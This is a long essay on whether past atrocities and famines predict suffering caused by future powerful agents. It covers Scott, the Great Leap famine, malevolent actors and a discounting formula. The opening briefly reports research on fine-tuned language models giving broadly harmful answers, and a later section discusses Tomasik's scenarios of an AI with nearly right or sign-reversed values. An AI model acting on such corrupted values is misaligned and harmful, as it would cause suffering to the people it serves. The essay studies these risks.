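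These experiments mostly measure what a model writes in answer to a short list of questions, and Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse rather than directed at a goal. They don't show that a model has a lasting wish to hurt anyone, or that its values would change as easily outside a laboratory. But more capable models were not less prone to the effect. It was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% of answers in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. Knowing that a future AI system is intelligent would therefore not be enough to predict whether it will be kind. We would also need to know how its developers trained it and whether later training could undo their work.

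## When well-meaning planners caused mass suffering

An agent made kind by training or reflection can still cause suffering if its plans go wrong. Several of the worst disasters of the twentieth century began as attempts to make poor people better off. These are the easiest cases for a defender of the discount to set aside only if the planners would have stopped once they knew what was happening, and if being cleverer would have been enough for them to find out. The defender may think they are the easiest on the grounds that nobody wanted the suffering and a cleverer planner would have foreseen it.

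### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), asked why so many well-intended schemes to improve people's lives ended in tragedy. He argued that the worst cases needed four conditions at once:

1. The state has a simplified picture of society, based on things officials can record, such as surnames, landholdings and standard measures.
2. Its leaders are confident that experts can redesign farms, cities and people's habits scientifically. Scott calls this outlook high modernism.
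3. The state has the power to impose the design and is willing to use force.
4. The people who have to live with the design are too weak to resist it, often because of war, revolution or colonial rule.

The first condition does no harm alone, and public health and poor relief depend on it. Scott thinks high modernism can lead to useful reforms if planners have to negotiate with organised citizens. He thinks plans that a state imposes tend to fail because they leave out practical knowledge that nobody has written down. His example is a work-to-rule strike, in which employees almost stop production by following every rule exactly, because the work normally gets done only when they improvise.

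*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott's explanation is like blaming the worst wildfires on undergrowth, drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist. The reviewer thinks Scott should have criticised authoritarianism first and planning second, and Scott's remarks about negotiation partly support this. But if power is the main problem, the case for discounting historical cruelty is weaker, because any agent far stronger than the people it plans for will meet Scott's last two conditions (a state willing to coerce and a society too weak to resist) if it is willing to use force for their own good.

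### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958, Mao Zedong and China's other leaders launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. China had little margin for error. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, cites estimates that put China's income per head in 1957 at about 4% of the American level. But its leaders had some reason for confidence, because output had grown quickly since the revolution and public health campaigns had almost eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera.

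Scott reviewed two histories of the famine, by Yang Jisheng and Frank Dikötter, for the London Review of Books in 2012. He writes that Mao set out to double steel production in a single year, from 5.3 to 10.7 million tons. The party merged farms into huge communes, abolished private plots and made villagers eat in communal dining halls. It sent millions of people to build dams and make steel, often leaving women and children to bring in the harvest. Officials also told farmers to plough a metre deep and plant seedlings close together, because they believed this would greatly increase yields.

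Provincial officials competed to promise record harvests and then reported achieving them. Mao often believed the reports. In August 1958, he asked officials in one county what they would do with all the extra food, and suggested that people could plant less and work half days.

A simple example shows how such reports can turn an adequate harvest into a famine. A village grows 100 tons of grain and needs 70. Its officials report 140. The state takes 30% of the reported harvest, or 42 tons, which leaves the village with 58, so it is 12 tons short. If the officials had told the truth, the state would have taken 30 tons and left exactly enough. In general, if they report $R$ tons, the village keeps

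$$100 - 0.3R,$$

so every ton they invent costs it 0.3 tons of real food. According to the state's records, though, the village still has 98 tons. When the villagers say they are starving, they seem to be hiding grain.

The Chinese government ran harsh campaigns against hiding grain. According to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*, officials beat to death people they suspected of hoarding and people who tried to escape to the cities.

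The leaders had a chance to change course in July 1959, when they met at Lushan. A retreat from the communes had already begun, and most delegates wanted to continue it. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, put their doubts to Mao respectfully. Mao treated this as a challenge to his leadership and denounced Peng and his allies as an "anti-party clique". Leaders who had agreed with Peng turned against him, and the party purged critics down to the villages. When the food minister then promised an excellent harvest, Mao pushed for much larger grain deliveries and said the peasants could eat chaff and herbs for half the year.

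The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller per person than the year before, yet the state took a larger share of it. Most of the victims died between January and April 1960, after the grain had run out. Militiamen stopped many who tried to flee. The government kept exporting grain to pay for industrial equipment. Mao received a frank report on mass starvation in October 1960, and within a month investigators were travelling to the provinces. By early 1961 the party had abandoned the main policies of the Great Leap and was importing grain.

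### How many people died

Published estimates of deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine run from 16.5 to 45 million. Ó Gráda puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million. Yang estimates 36 million. Dikötter reached 45 million by raising the demographers' highest estimate, because party archives recorded more deaths than the local histories that estimate relied on.

Much of the disagreement over the famine's death toll is about how many people would have died anyway. China had about 650 million people, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by 1 per 1,000 a year adds about 2 million deaths to the toll over three years. Dikötter assumed a normal rate of 10 per 1,000. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, because the rate was probably about 25 just after the revolution and the Communists could hardly have cut it so far in less than a decade.

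### Why productive regions starved

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the countryside had enough food on average even after the state had taken its share. They estimate that the 1959 harvest left rural people about 2,329 calories per person per day. Heavy work and healthy child development required an average of 1,871. They put the amount needed to stay alive at only 804, though the evidence for that figure is thin. Ó Gráda warns that the official harvest data may still be inflated, in which case there was less food than these estimates suggest.

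If there was enough food on average, some places must have had far too little. Meng and colleagues found no clear relationship between food production and mortality across provinces in ordinary years, but during the famine, provinces that produced more food per person had higher death rates. To guard against false reports, they estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and population. They found a similar pattern among counties, where they gauged the famine's severity by how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990.

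Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's deliveries in advance, using old harvest figures, and took a larger share from productive regions. In their example, two rural regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. One harvest in five is bad, and the planner sets deliveries so that everyone eats the same amount on average.

| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
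| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| State takes (−) or gives (+) | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Harvests in both regions fall by 20%, but region A loses more tons because it grows more. Since the state takes the same amount as usual, only the more productive region goes hungry. This can happen even if nobody lies, though lies about earlier harvests would make it worse.

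Meng and colleagues estimate that this system caused 32 to 43% of the famine deaths, which leaves most of them to other causes, including the policies of the Great Leap itself. Their main sample leaves out Sichuan, Gansu, Guizhou and Qinghai, which Scott lists among the six worst-hit provinces, although they report that the pattern holds in a larger sample. Ó Gráda found instead that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell most. The two findings are only partly compatible, since a province can grow a lot of grain and still be poor.

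### Whether the planners were benevolent

One could object that these planners were never kind, and that they cared more about the plan and their own power than about the people the plan was supposed to help. If so, the famine is weak evidence of what benevolent agents would do.

A government that cared mainly about preventing deaths would have looked harder for hunger and opened the granaries sooner. Mao punished the people who warned him, and the state kept exporting grain while villagers starved. When it finally sent large amounts of food to the countryside in 1961, it used up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to feed over 150 million people for a year at the calorie values Meng and colleagues use.

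Other evidence suggests that the leaders didn't know how bad the famine was. Scott holds Mao responsible for the violent system that caused the deaths, but concludes that Mao didn't intend them in the way Hitler intended the deaths of the Jews. Mao complained that officials wouldn't tell him the truth, and sometimes praised those who did, as long as they didn't threaten his position. Ó Gráda thinks it plausible that the leaders took a long time to grasp the scale of the famine.

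Error and cruelty both contributed to the Great Leap Forward famine. The early plans for communes and giant harvests were mistakes, but many local officials could see people dying, and it was cruel of them to carry on. By the summer of 1959, Mao had received enough warning that his later ignorance was partly his own choice. Truly benevolent leaders would probably have prevented many of the deaths that followed the Lushan Conference that summer.

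Kindness might not have prevented all of the suffering. Meng and colleagues report that in an earlier version of their model, a planner who wanted the greatest total welfare still took too much from productive regions after a bad harvest, because he had to fix deliveries in advance. But if he admitted that he couldn't see the harvest, his concern for welfare would have given him a reason to leave a margin for error. In the table, taking 100 tons from region A instead of 106 would have left everyone with enough to eat.

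### Other doctrines, other disasters

The Chinese leaders were communists, but people with quite different beliefs have made similar mistakes. A potato blight destroyed a large part of Ireland's main food crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. The British government wanted to relieve hunger without damaging trade or making the poor dependent on the state. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official in charge of relief, believed that merchants would bring in food if the government didn't compete with them. But labourers who had lost their potatoes had very little money to buy food.

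In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day, showing that direct relief was possible. The government closed them that autumn and left local Irish taxpayers to pay for further relief, although the famine lasted for years. About a million people died. Newspapers reported the suffering, but ministers answered mainly to British voters and taxpayers, and few Irish people could vote. Trevelyan's benevolence is also open to doubt, since he thought Providence had sent the famine to cure deeper faults in Irish society.

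Officials in British India learned the wrong lesson from a successful famine relief effort. Richard Temple prevented mass starvation in Bihar in 1874 by importing rice from Burma. The feedback he received came from his superiors, who criticised him for spending too much, rather than from the people who needed the food. During the next great famine, in 1877, he cut the ration on relief works in southern India to about a pound of grain a day, plus a small coin, for a man doing heavy labour. More than five million people died in that famine.

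Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanzania, wanted scattered farming families to live in villages where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water. At first he insisted that moving be voluntary, but few families moved, and in 1973 he made it compulsory. Over the next three years, officials moved several million people, sometimes burning their houses so that they couldn't return. The planners believed that people would farm more productively in large, orderly villages. They often chose sites near roads without asking farmers about soil or water, and many families ended up a long walk from their fields. Food production fell, partly because of drought. Far fewer people died than in China, in part because the government admitted the shortage and imported food.

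Doctors performed lobotomies without a dictator directing them. In 1935, the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating severe mental illness by having a surgeon destroy connections in the front of the brain. He believed the illness came from abnormally fixed nerve pathways. After following his first 20 patients for only a short time, he reported that 14 had recovered or improved. He received a share of a Nobel Prize for the operation in 1949. Surgeons performed about 40,000 lobotomies in the United States. Some patients died, and many others became apathetic or childlike.

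Hospital staff often counted a lobotomy as a success if it made the patient quieter. But the operation could do this by damaging people's ability to care about anything, including what had been done to them, so the worse the damage, the less they complained. American newspapers were free to investigate, yet many praised the operation.

### Whether smarter planners would know better

A more intelligent Moniz might have demanded longer trials and better comparisons. An optimist could similarly say that more capable agents will understand farms, economies and brains better, and will make fewer fatal mistakes.

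The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge a planner needs is dispersed among millions of people, each of whom knows about a particular place and moment. He thought prices could coordinate this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. A central planner would have to find out about the mine and then work out who could best do without tin.

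DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, treats Scott's book as the final stage of the long argument by Hayek's school of economists against central planning. Scott denies that his book argues for unrestricted markets. He points out that markets simplify too, since they reduce quality to a price, and "money talks, not people". A hungry Irish labourer with no money had no effect on the price of grain, however well he knew his own situation.

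Some of the knowledge planners lacked in 1959 is now easy to obtain. The Chinese government often took more than a year to verify a harvest, and many villages had no telephone or telegraph. Governments can now estimate harvests by satellite while the crops are still growing. The part of the famine caused by slow information should therefore count for much less as evidence about advanced agents.

The harder problem is that people have reasons to lie to a powerful planner. Chinese officials sometimes exaggerated harvests to win promotion, but they had also understated them for years to keep more grain. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that the harvest was good. He thinks there is an 80% chance that a village will report hunger if the harvest was bad, but a 70% chance that it will do so even if the harvest was good, in order to keep its grain. After such a report, he should still be

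$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.7}{0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 89\%$$

sure that the harvest was good. His reasoning is perfect, and he ignores a starving village. If a source with no reason to lie reported hunger in 80% of bad years and only 5% of good ones, the same calculation would leave him only 36% sure. What he needs is a better source, and more intelligence doesn't automatically give him one. It could help him find one, for example by measuring the harvest himself, but only if he wants to know and people can't hide the answer from him.

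In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democratic country with a relatively free press. He reasoned that reporters tell the government about hunger early and voters give it a reason to act. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, and officials played it down until a Calcutta newspaper, *The Statesman*, published photographs of the dying. India has had serious crop failures since independence in 1947 but no famine on that scale. Mao made a similar point in 1962, when he told party officials that without democracy they would not understand what was happening below them.

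Critics have cited the food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, which happened under elected governments but killed far fewer people than the great famines. Sen also recognised that a free press is better at exposing sudden disasters than ordinary deprivation. Deaths from ordinary deprivation in India rarely made headlines, but he and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's higher normal death rate caused as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine had in total.

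A benevolent planner would want to know about problems with his plan even if no election forced him to act on them. But he would have to let people criticise the plan, and stop it when he found they were right. A planner who is very confident in his model may find this harder than a modest one, and a long record of being right would make him more confident.

### Errors about who can suffer

Feedback of this kind works only if the planner accepts that the people complaining are suffering. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. Some feared that the drugs were too dangerous for babies, and many believed that newborns couldn't feel pain as adults do. Doctors who believed this could explain the babies' crying as a reflex. The practice changed after parents protested and researchers led by Kanwaljeet Anand showed in 1987 that premature babies who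 received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller stress reactions and fewer complications.

These doctors were highly intelligent, and they were about as benevolent as planners ever are, since they were trying to save the babies' lives. More complaints from the babies would not have corrected them, because they misunderstood what the complaints meant. Correcting them took researchers who doubted their interpretation and adults who could argue on the babies' behalf.

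Animals and digital minds could be in a similar position. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI systems with society's present values could preserve its moral blind spots, even permanently. A system that adopted the surgeons' beliefs in 1980 would have had no reason to look for pain in newborns. Better science should reduce such errors where scientists know how to test for suffering, as they largely do in babies, but there is not yet an agreed test for suffering in software.

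### Tomasik's near misses

A planner can also do harm when its goal is almost right. In Reducing Suffering's *Near miss*, Brian Tomasik argues that an AI system with nearly human values could cause more suffering than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. The paperclip maker has no particular reason to create minds, whereas a system with values close to ours might create vast numbers of them.

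In one of his examples, people ask an AI system to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The system's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates creatures with severe mental illness. It wants them to be happy and believes they are. Like the surgeons, it could misread their distress.

In his other, much more extreme example, the system has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it tries to minimise what it should maximise. Tomasik calls this a toy example, and engineers could guard against it with repeated checks. But people do sometimes reverse an instruction by accident. In 2016, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff who was asked about a fraudulent email typed "legitimate" instead of "illegitimate". Hackers got into the campaign chairman's account as a result, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

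Even a tiny chance that an error reverses a system's goal of reducing suffering can matter, because there is much more room to increase suffering than to reduce it. Call the suffering we should expect by default 1 unit, and suppose the worst possible future contains a million units. The system can prevent at most 1 unit. If the chance of reversal is above one in a million, the expected suffering it causes is greater than the most it could prevent. Tomasik describes this calculation as simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. The result depends on the probability of a very specific error, which nobody knows how to estimate.

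He also suggests that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Without any such work, a near miss would be very unlikely because the system's goals would have little to do with human values. Perfect work would prevent a near miss by giving the system exactly the right goals. It is hard to know whether we have passed the point where the risk is highest.

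Tomasik isn't sure whether a system with almost-right values would cause more suffering overall than a paperclip maker. A system that had learned most of what humans care about might at least avoid creating the worst agony, while a paperclip maker would simulate tortured animals if that helped it make paperclips. The error in the first system's values could also distort its concept of a mind so badly that it created few beings capable of suffering.

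In response to such worries, the Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) recommends a "fail-safe" approach, in which developers focus on avoiding the worst outcomes because this might be much easier than getting every value right. A planner who followed this principle in China would have set the grain quotas low enough for the villages to survive a bad harvest, even if that meant building fewer steel mills.

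## Calculating how much of the historical evidence remains

Better agents would probably starve fewer people by mistake, but they wouldn't necessarily make fewer threats or give up profitable cruelty. Anyone who wants a single figure for the discount therefore has to judge each mechanism separately and combine the results. The answer will be imprecise because the inputs are rough judgements, but a formula can show which judgements matter most and help catch mistakes in combining them.

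### A formula for the retained weight

Start with a past case and estimate what share of its suffering came from each of the four mechanisms. Then suppose that some assumption about future agents is true, for example that everyone with great power will be rational and at least mildly kind. For each mechanism, estimate its persistence, meaning how far it would still operate among such agents, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as before). Finally, estimate the probability $p$ that the assumption is true. The case then keeps a weight of

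$$W = p \times \sum_i s_i k_i + (1 - p),$$

where $s_i$ is the share of mechanism $i$ and $k_i$ is its persistence. The last term covers the possibility that the assumption is false. Future agents would then resemble past ones, and the case would keep its full weight.

The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Mechanism | Share | Persistence | Share × persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty as an end | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
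| By-product of profitable use | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Threat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Mistaken plan | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.48 |

Cruelty for its own sake has the lowest persistence because even mild sympathy discourages it. Profitable use gets 0.5 because mildly sympathetic agents won't accept a large loss to avoid it. Threats get 0.6 because transparency and binding promises would prevent only some of them. Mistakes get 0.5 because better forecasts don't correct errors about who can suffer.

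If $p$ is 0.7, the retained weight is 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 = 0.636. Someone equally confident in the assumption who thinks it would remove all four mechanisms gets a retained weight of 0.3.

The weight given to the historical record can change a person's beliefs a lot. Suppose that before looking at history, she gives a 10% chance to the claim that powerful agents will go on causing mass suffering. If the record at full weight multiplies the odds of this claim by 20, the chance rises to 69%. At a weight of $W$, the record multiplies the odds by $20^W$ instead, so the chance rises to 43% at a weight of 0.636 and 21% at 0.3.

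People will disagree about the shares, since a whipping on a plantation was both a threat and part of making a profit. But whatever the shares are, the total in the table must lie between the lowest and highest persistence figures, so the retained weight is between 0.51 and 0.72.

The last term may give the historical record too much weight. The assumption could be false because an AI system with very strange goals has taken control, and human hatred would be weak evidence about such a system. If past cases kept only 80% of their weight when the assumption was false, the result would be 0.576.

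### When a large discount is justified

The discount is 1 minus the retained weight, which simplifies to

$$1 - W = p \times \left(1 - \sum_i s_i k_i\right).$$

The discount is the product of two probabilities, so it can't be larger than either one. Discounting a case by 90% therefore requires near certainty both that the assumption is true and that it would remove the mechanisms behind the case. This table gives the weight the case retains for different values of each probability.

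| Probability of the assumption | Total persistence 0.10 | Total persistence 0.48 | Total persistence 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

In the right-hand column, even a person who is 99% sure of the assumption should discount the case by only 20%. More confidence about what future agents will be like doesn't justify a much larger discount if such agents would still have reasons to cause the suffering.

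A large discount can be reasonable in some cases. If a famine happened only because harvest reports arrived late, and future governments will almost certainly measure harvests by satellite, its weight could fall to 0.11. The discount for Leopold's Congo would be smaller. If 60% of the suffering there was a by-product of profit and 40% came from threats, the persistence figures in the example give a total of 0.54 and a retained weight of 0.68.

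### Why a kind majority may not be enough

It is easy to overestimate $p$ by thinking about a typical future agent. The assumption has to hold for everyone with enough power to cause mass suffering. Suppose there are 50 such actors, and each has a 1% chance of being malevolent. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one is malevolent is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

Someone who is 99% sure about each actor should therefore be only 61% sure about all of them. In the worked example, using 0.61 instead of 0.99 for $p$ raises the retained weight from 0.49 to 0.69.

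Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people may be more common among the powerful than in the general population. They define malevolent people as those who clearly have very high levels of at least some of four traits: sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own benefit). Such people often want power more than others do, and in an unstable country without the rule of law, anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage.

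Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had a film made of the execution of men who had plotted to kill him, and his minister Albert Speer said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over again.

It is harder to show that these traits caused the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may notice more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personalities. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused much less harm, which suggests a leader's character makes some difference.

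The essay *What is malevolence?* gives figures that help to check the 1% assumption. It cites a meta-analysis of 16 samples, with 11,497 adults in total, that put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%. The figure was 1.2% on a checklist that critics say puts too much emphasis on criminal behaviour, and 12.9% in samples of managers, executives and certain other professionals. If the same rates applied to 50 powerful actors, the chance of at least one psychopath would be:

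| Chance for each actor | Chance of at least one among 50 |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 45% |
| 4.5% | 90% |
| 12.9% | 99.9% |

These figures don't directly measure the risk of atrocity. Many people with psychopathic traits are not sadists, and many are impulsive, which makes it harder to win and keep power. The essay also reports that nearly 17% of more than 37,000 people surveyed agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. But someone thinking of a war criminal could agree with this without wanting to hurt anybody else.

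The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because the same political conditions affect many leaders. Suppose there is a 10% chance that future politics will favour ruthless people. If it does, each actor has a 10% chance of being malevolent, and if it doesn't, none of them is. Each actor's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one malevolent actor falls from 39% to 10%. But if politics did favour the ruthless, about five malevolent actors would hold power at once, and they would be harder to restrain.

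An optimist can reasonably reply that kinder actors will restrain the malevolent ones. If the majority can stop nine out of ten malevolent actors, the chance that at least one goes unrestrained falls from 39% to about 5%, and the retained weight in the example falls to 0.51. Democracy and the separation of powers exist partly to restrain such actors.

But restraint has to keep working over time. If 50 new actors replace the old ones each generation and the majority always stops nine out of ten malevolent actors, the chance that at least one goes unrestrained climbs back to 39% after ten generations. Kind actors may also hesitate to confront somebody who can hurt the people they want to protect.

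In this example, concentrating power in one ruler would reduce the chance of a malevolent actor to 1%, but nobody could restrain that ruler. Althaus and Baumann worry particularly about a dictator who gains permanent control of the world through advanced AI and becomes immortal by uploading his mind to a computer. They suggest developing tests for malevolence that candidates for powerful positions can't cheat, though they warn that a government could misuse such tests to label its opponents psychopaths.

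Even if these measures worked perfectly, much of the suffering would remain. Althaus and Baumann themselves say that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination.

### How a larger population changes the total

The retained weight reflects whether the causes of past suffering will continue, not how many beings they will affect. Total suffering can rise even while the average falls, as one of West's commenters pointed out. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, quotes two estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of how many people are still to be born, a main estimate of 10^24 and a more restricted one of 10^14. If only one future person in a billion suffers severely because of what powerful agents do, there would be 10^15 victims on the main estimate, more than 8,000 times the number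 of people who have ever lived, and 100,000 on the restricted one.

When estimating total suffering, uncertainty about the population therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about the discount. Raising the discount from 36% to 70% cuts the weight of the evidence roughly in half, while these two population estimates differ by a factor of ten billion.

People counting victims can easily overlook an increase if their own lives are improving. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide points out that technology has enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth while plausibly improving the average human life, with factory farming as its main example. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the number of animals per human to fall, because people may stop farming animals and wild populations have been shrinking. But the total number of animals could still rise if people took them to other planets.

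### Common errors

The most serious error is to treat "rational" as if it meant "kind". Someone makes this error in the formula by combining the probability of a modest assumption with the persistence figures for a much stronger one. Suppose it is 90% likely that future agents will be very good at getting what they want, but only 30% likely that they will care deeply about every being that can suffer. The first assumption would leave most of the four mechanisms in place, while the second would remove nearly all of them.

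| Assumption | Probability | Total persistence | Retained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are skilled at getting what they want | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Agents care deeply about all who can suffer | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Skill in the probability, kindness in the persistence | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Either assumption justifies a discount of 20 to 26%, but mixing them produces a 78% discount. An analyst can check for this error by stating the assumption in one sentence and using the same sentence to estimate both the probability and the persistence.

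People can also count the same reason twice. Somebody might calculate a weight of 0.636 and then halve it because people have been growing kinder. But the assumption already included kindness, so the second reduction needs a new fact to support it. Jacy (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay for the Sentience Institute, warns about this double counting when listing arguments for and against a good future. Historical progress and good intentions overlap as reasons for optimism, because people brought about some of that progress intentionally. Jacy divides each overlapping piece of evidence among the arguments it supports, according to how well it fits each one.

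Another error is to discount atrocities while keeping moral progress at full weight. Suppose past cruelty multiplies the odds of future mass suffering by 20, and past moral progress divides them by 10. If the starting chance is 10%, the whole record raises it to 18%. If cruelty gets a weight of 0.3 and progress keeps a weight of 1, the record instead lowers the chance to 3%. With both at 0.3, the record still raises it, but only to 12%.

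Kruus gives a reason to discount both. He cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined towards chance about five years out, and notes that some demographers won't forecast population beyond about 30 years. So it would be surprising if we could extend the trend of moral progress over millions of years. The same doubt should make people less confident that future agents will be rational and kind, which also lowers $p$.

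Independent evidence that the causes of progress will outlast the causes of cruelty can justify unequal weights. Huemer's theory that people gradually discover moral truths would be such a reason if it were correct, but anyone who relies on it should include the chance that it is wrong in the calculation.

### Published models of the future's value

Most published models address a broader question, whether the future will be good or bad overall. Their results depend heavily on whose suffering the model includes and whether the future's overall value can be negative.

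Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled what would happen if humanity as we know it settled space. The expected value is positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons, so compared with an insect that has a million, a human counts 86,000 times as much under the first method but only about 290 times as much under the second. Under the second method, the suffering of wild animals outweighs human happiness, and we can't determine from historical evidence which method is right.

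Jacy scored the arguments for and against a good future and combined the scores in different ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages show how the total varies with the method and with whose scores are used, not how likely good or bad futures are. Jacy advises taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt".

A more recent model in MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, first published by Forethought, uses only two factors:

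$$\text{expected value} \approx S \times F.$$

Here $S$ is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of the future's value this century, and $F$ is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a fraction of the best feasible value. With illustrative values of 0.8 for $S$ and 0.1 for $F$, raising $F$ by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising $S$ by one point.

MacAskill assumes that $F$ is positive, but a positive average can include terrible futures. An $F$ of 0.1 could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.1, or that 95% of them are worth about 0.16 and the other 5% are as bad as the best future is good. The two cases look the same in the model, though only the second contains an obvious s-risk. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that the series that includes this model left out negative futures to keep its argument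 focused, not because he and MacAskill think they are very unlikely in absolute terms.

Other models also leave out futures with negative value. *How binary is longterm value* assumes for simplicity that the future's value can't be negative. *The case for trying to make good futures better* supposes that if humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a near-best future, and that every other future is 1% as good. These assumptions may be harmless when comparing good futures, but they mean the models can't be used to estimate how likely an s-risk is.

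MacAskill also shows why estimating each factor separately can be misleading. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with $F$ at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with $F$ at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, $F$ is 10%. But if we learn that only our own efforts prevented a catastrophe, the world is probably badly run, and the expected value of $F$ falls to 1.9%. Kindness and restraint could be linked in a similar way. A world where a malevolent person can take power may also have few people who can stop him.

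Kruus finds that if we knew nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, reducing existential risk would be less cost-effective than giving to certain global health charities. He thinks such complete ignorance may be plausible, and that some weaker form of it is probable.

The expected value of the future might not exist. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution like the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common enough that the average of many draws never converges. Ordinary expected value theory then can't rank any real option above another, though Wilkinson thinks a suitable extension of the theory could solve the problem. The weight the historical evidence retains always lies between 0 and 1, so its expected value does exist. But the problem can return when that weight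 is multiplied by the number of beings who might exist.
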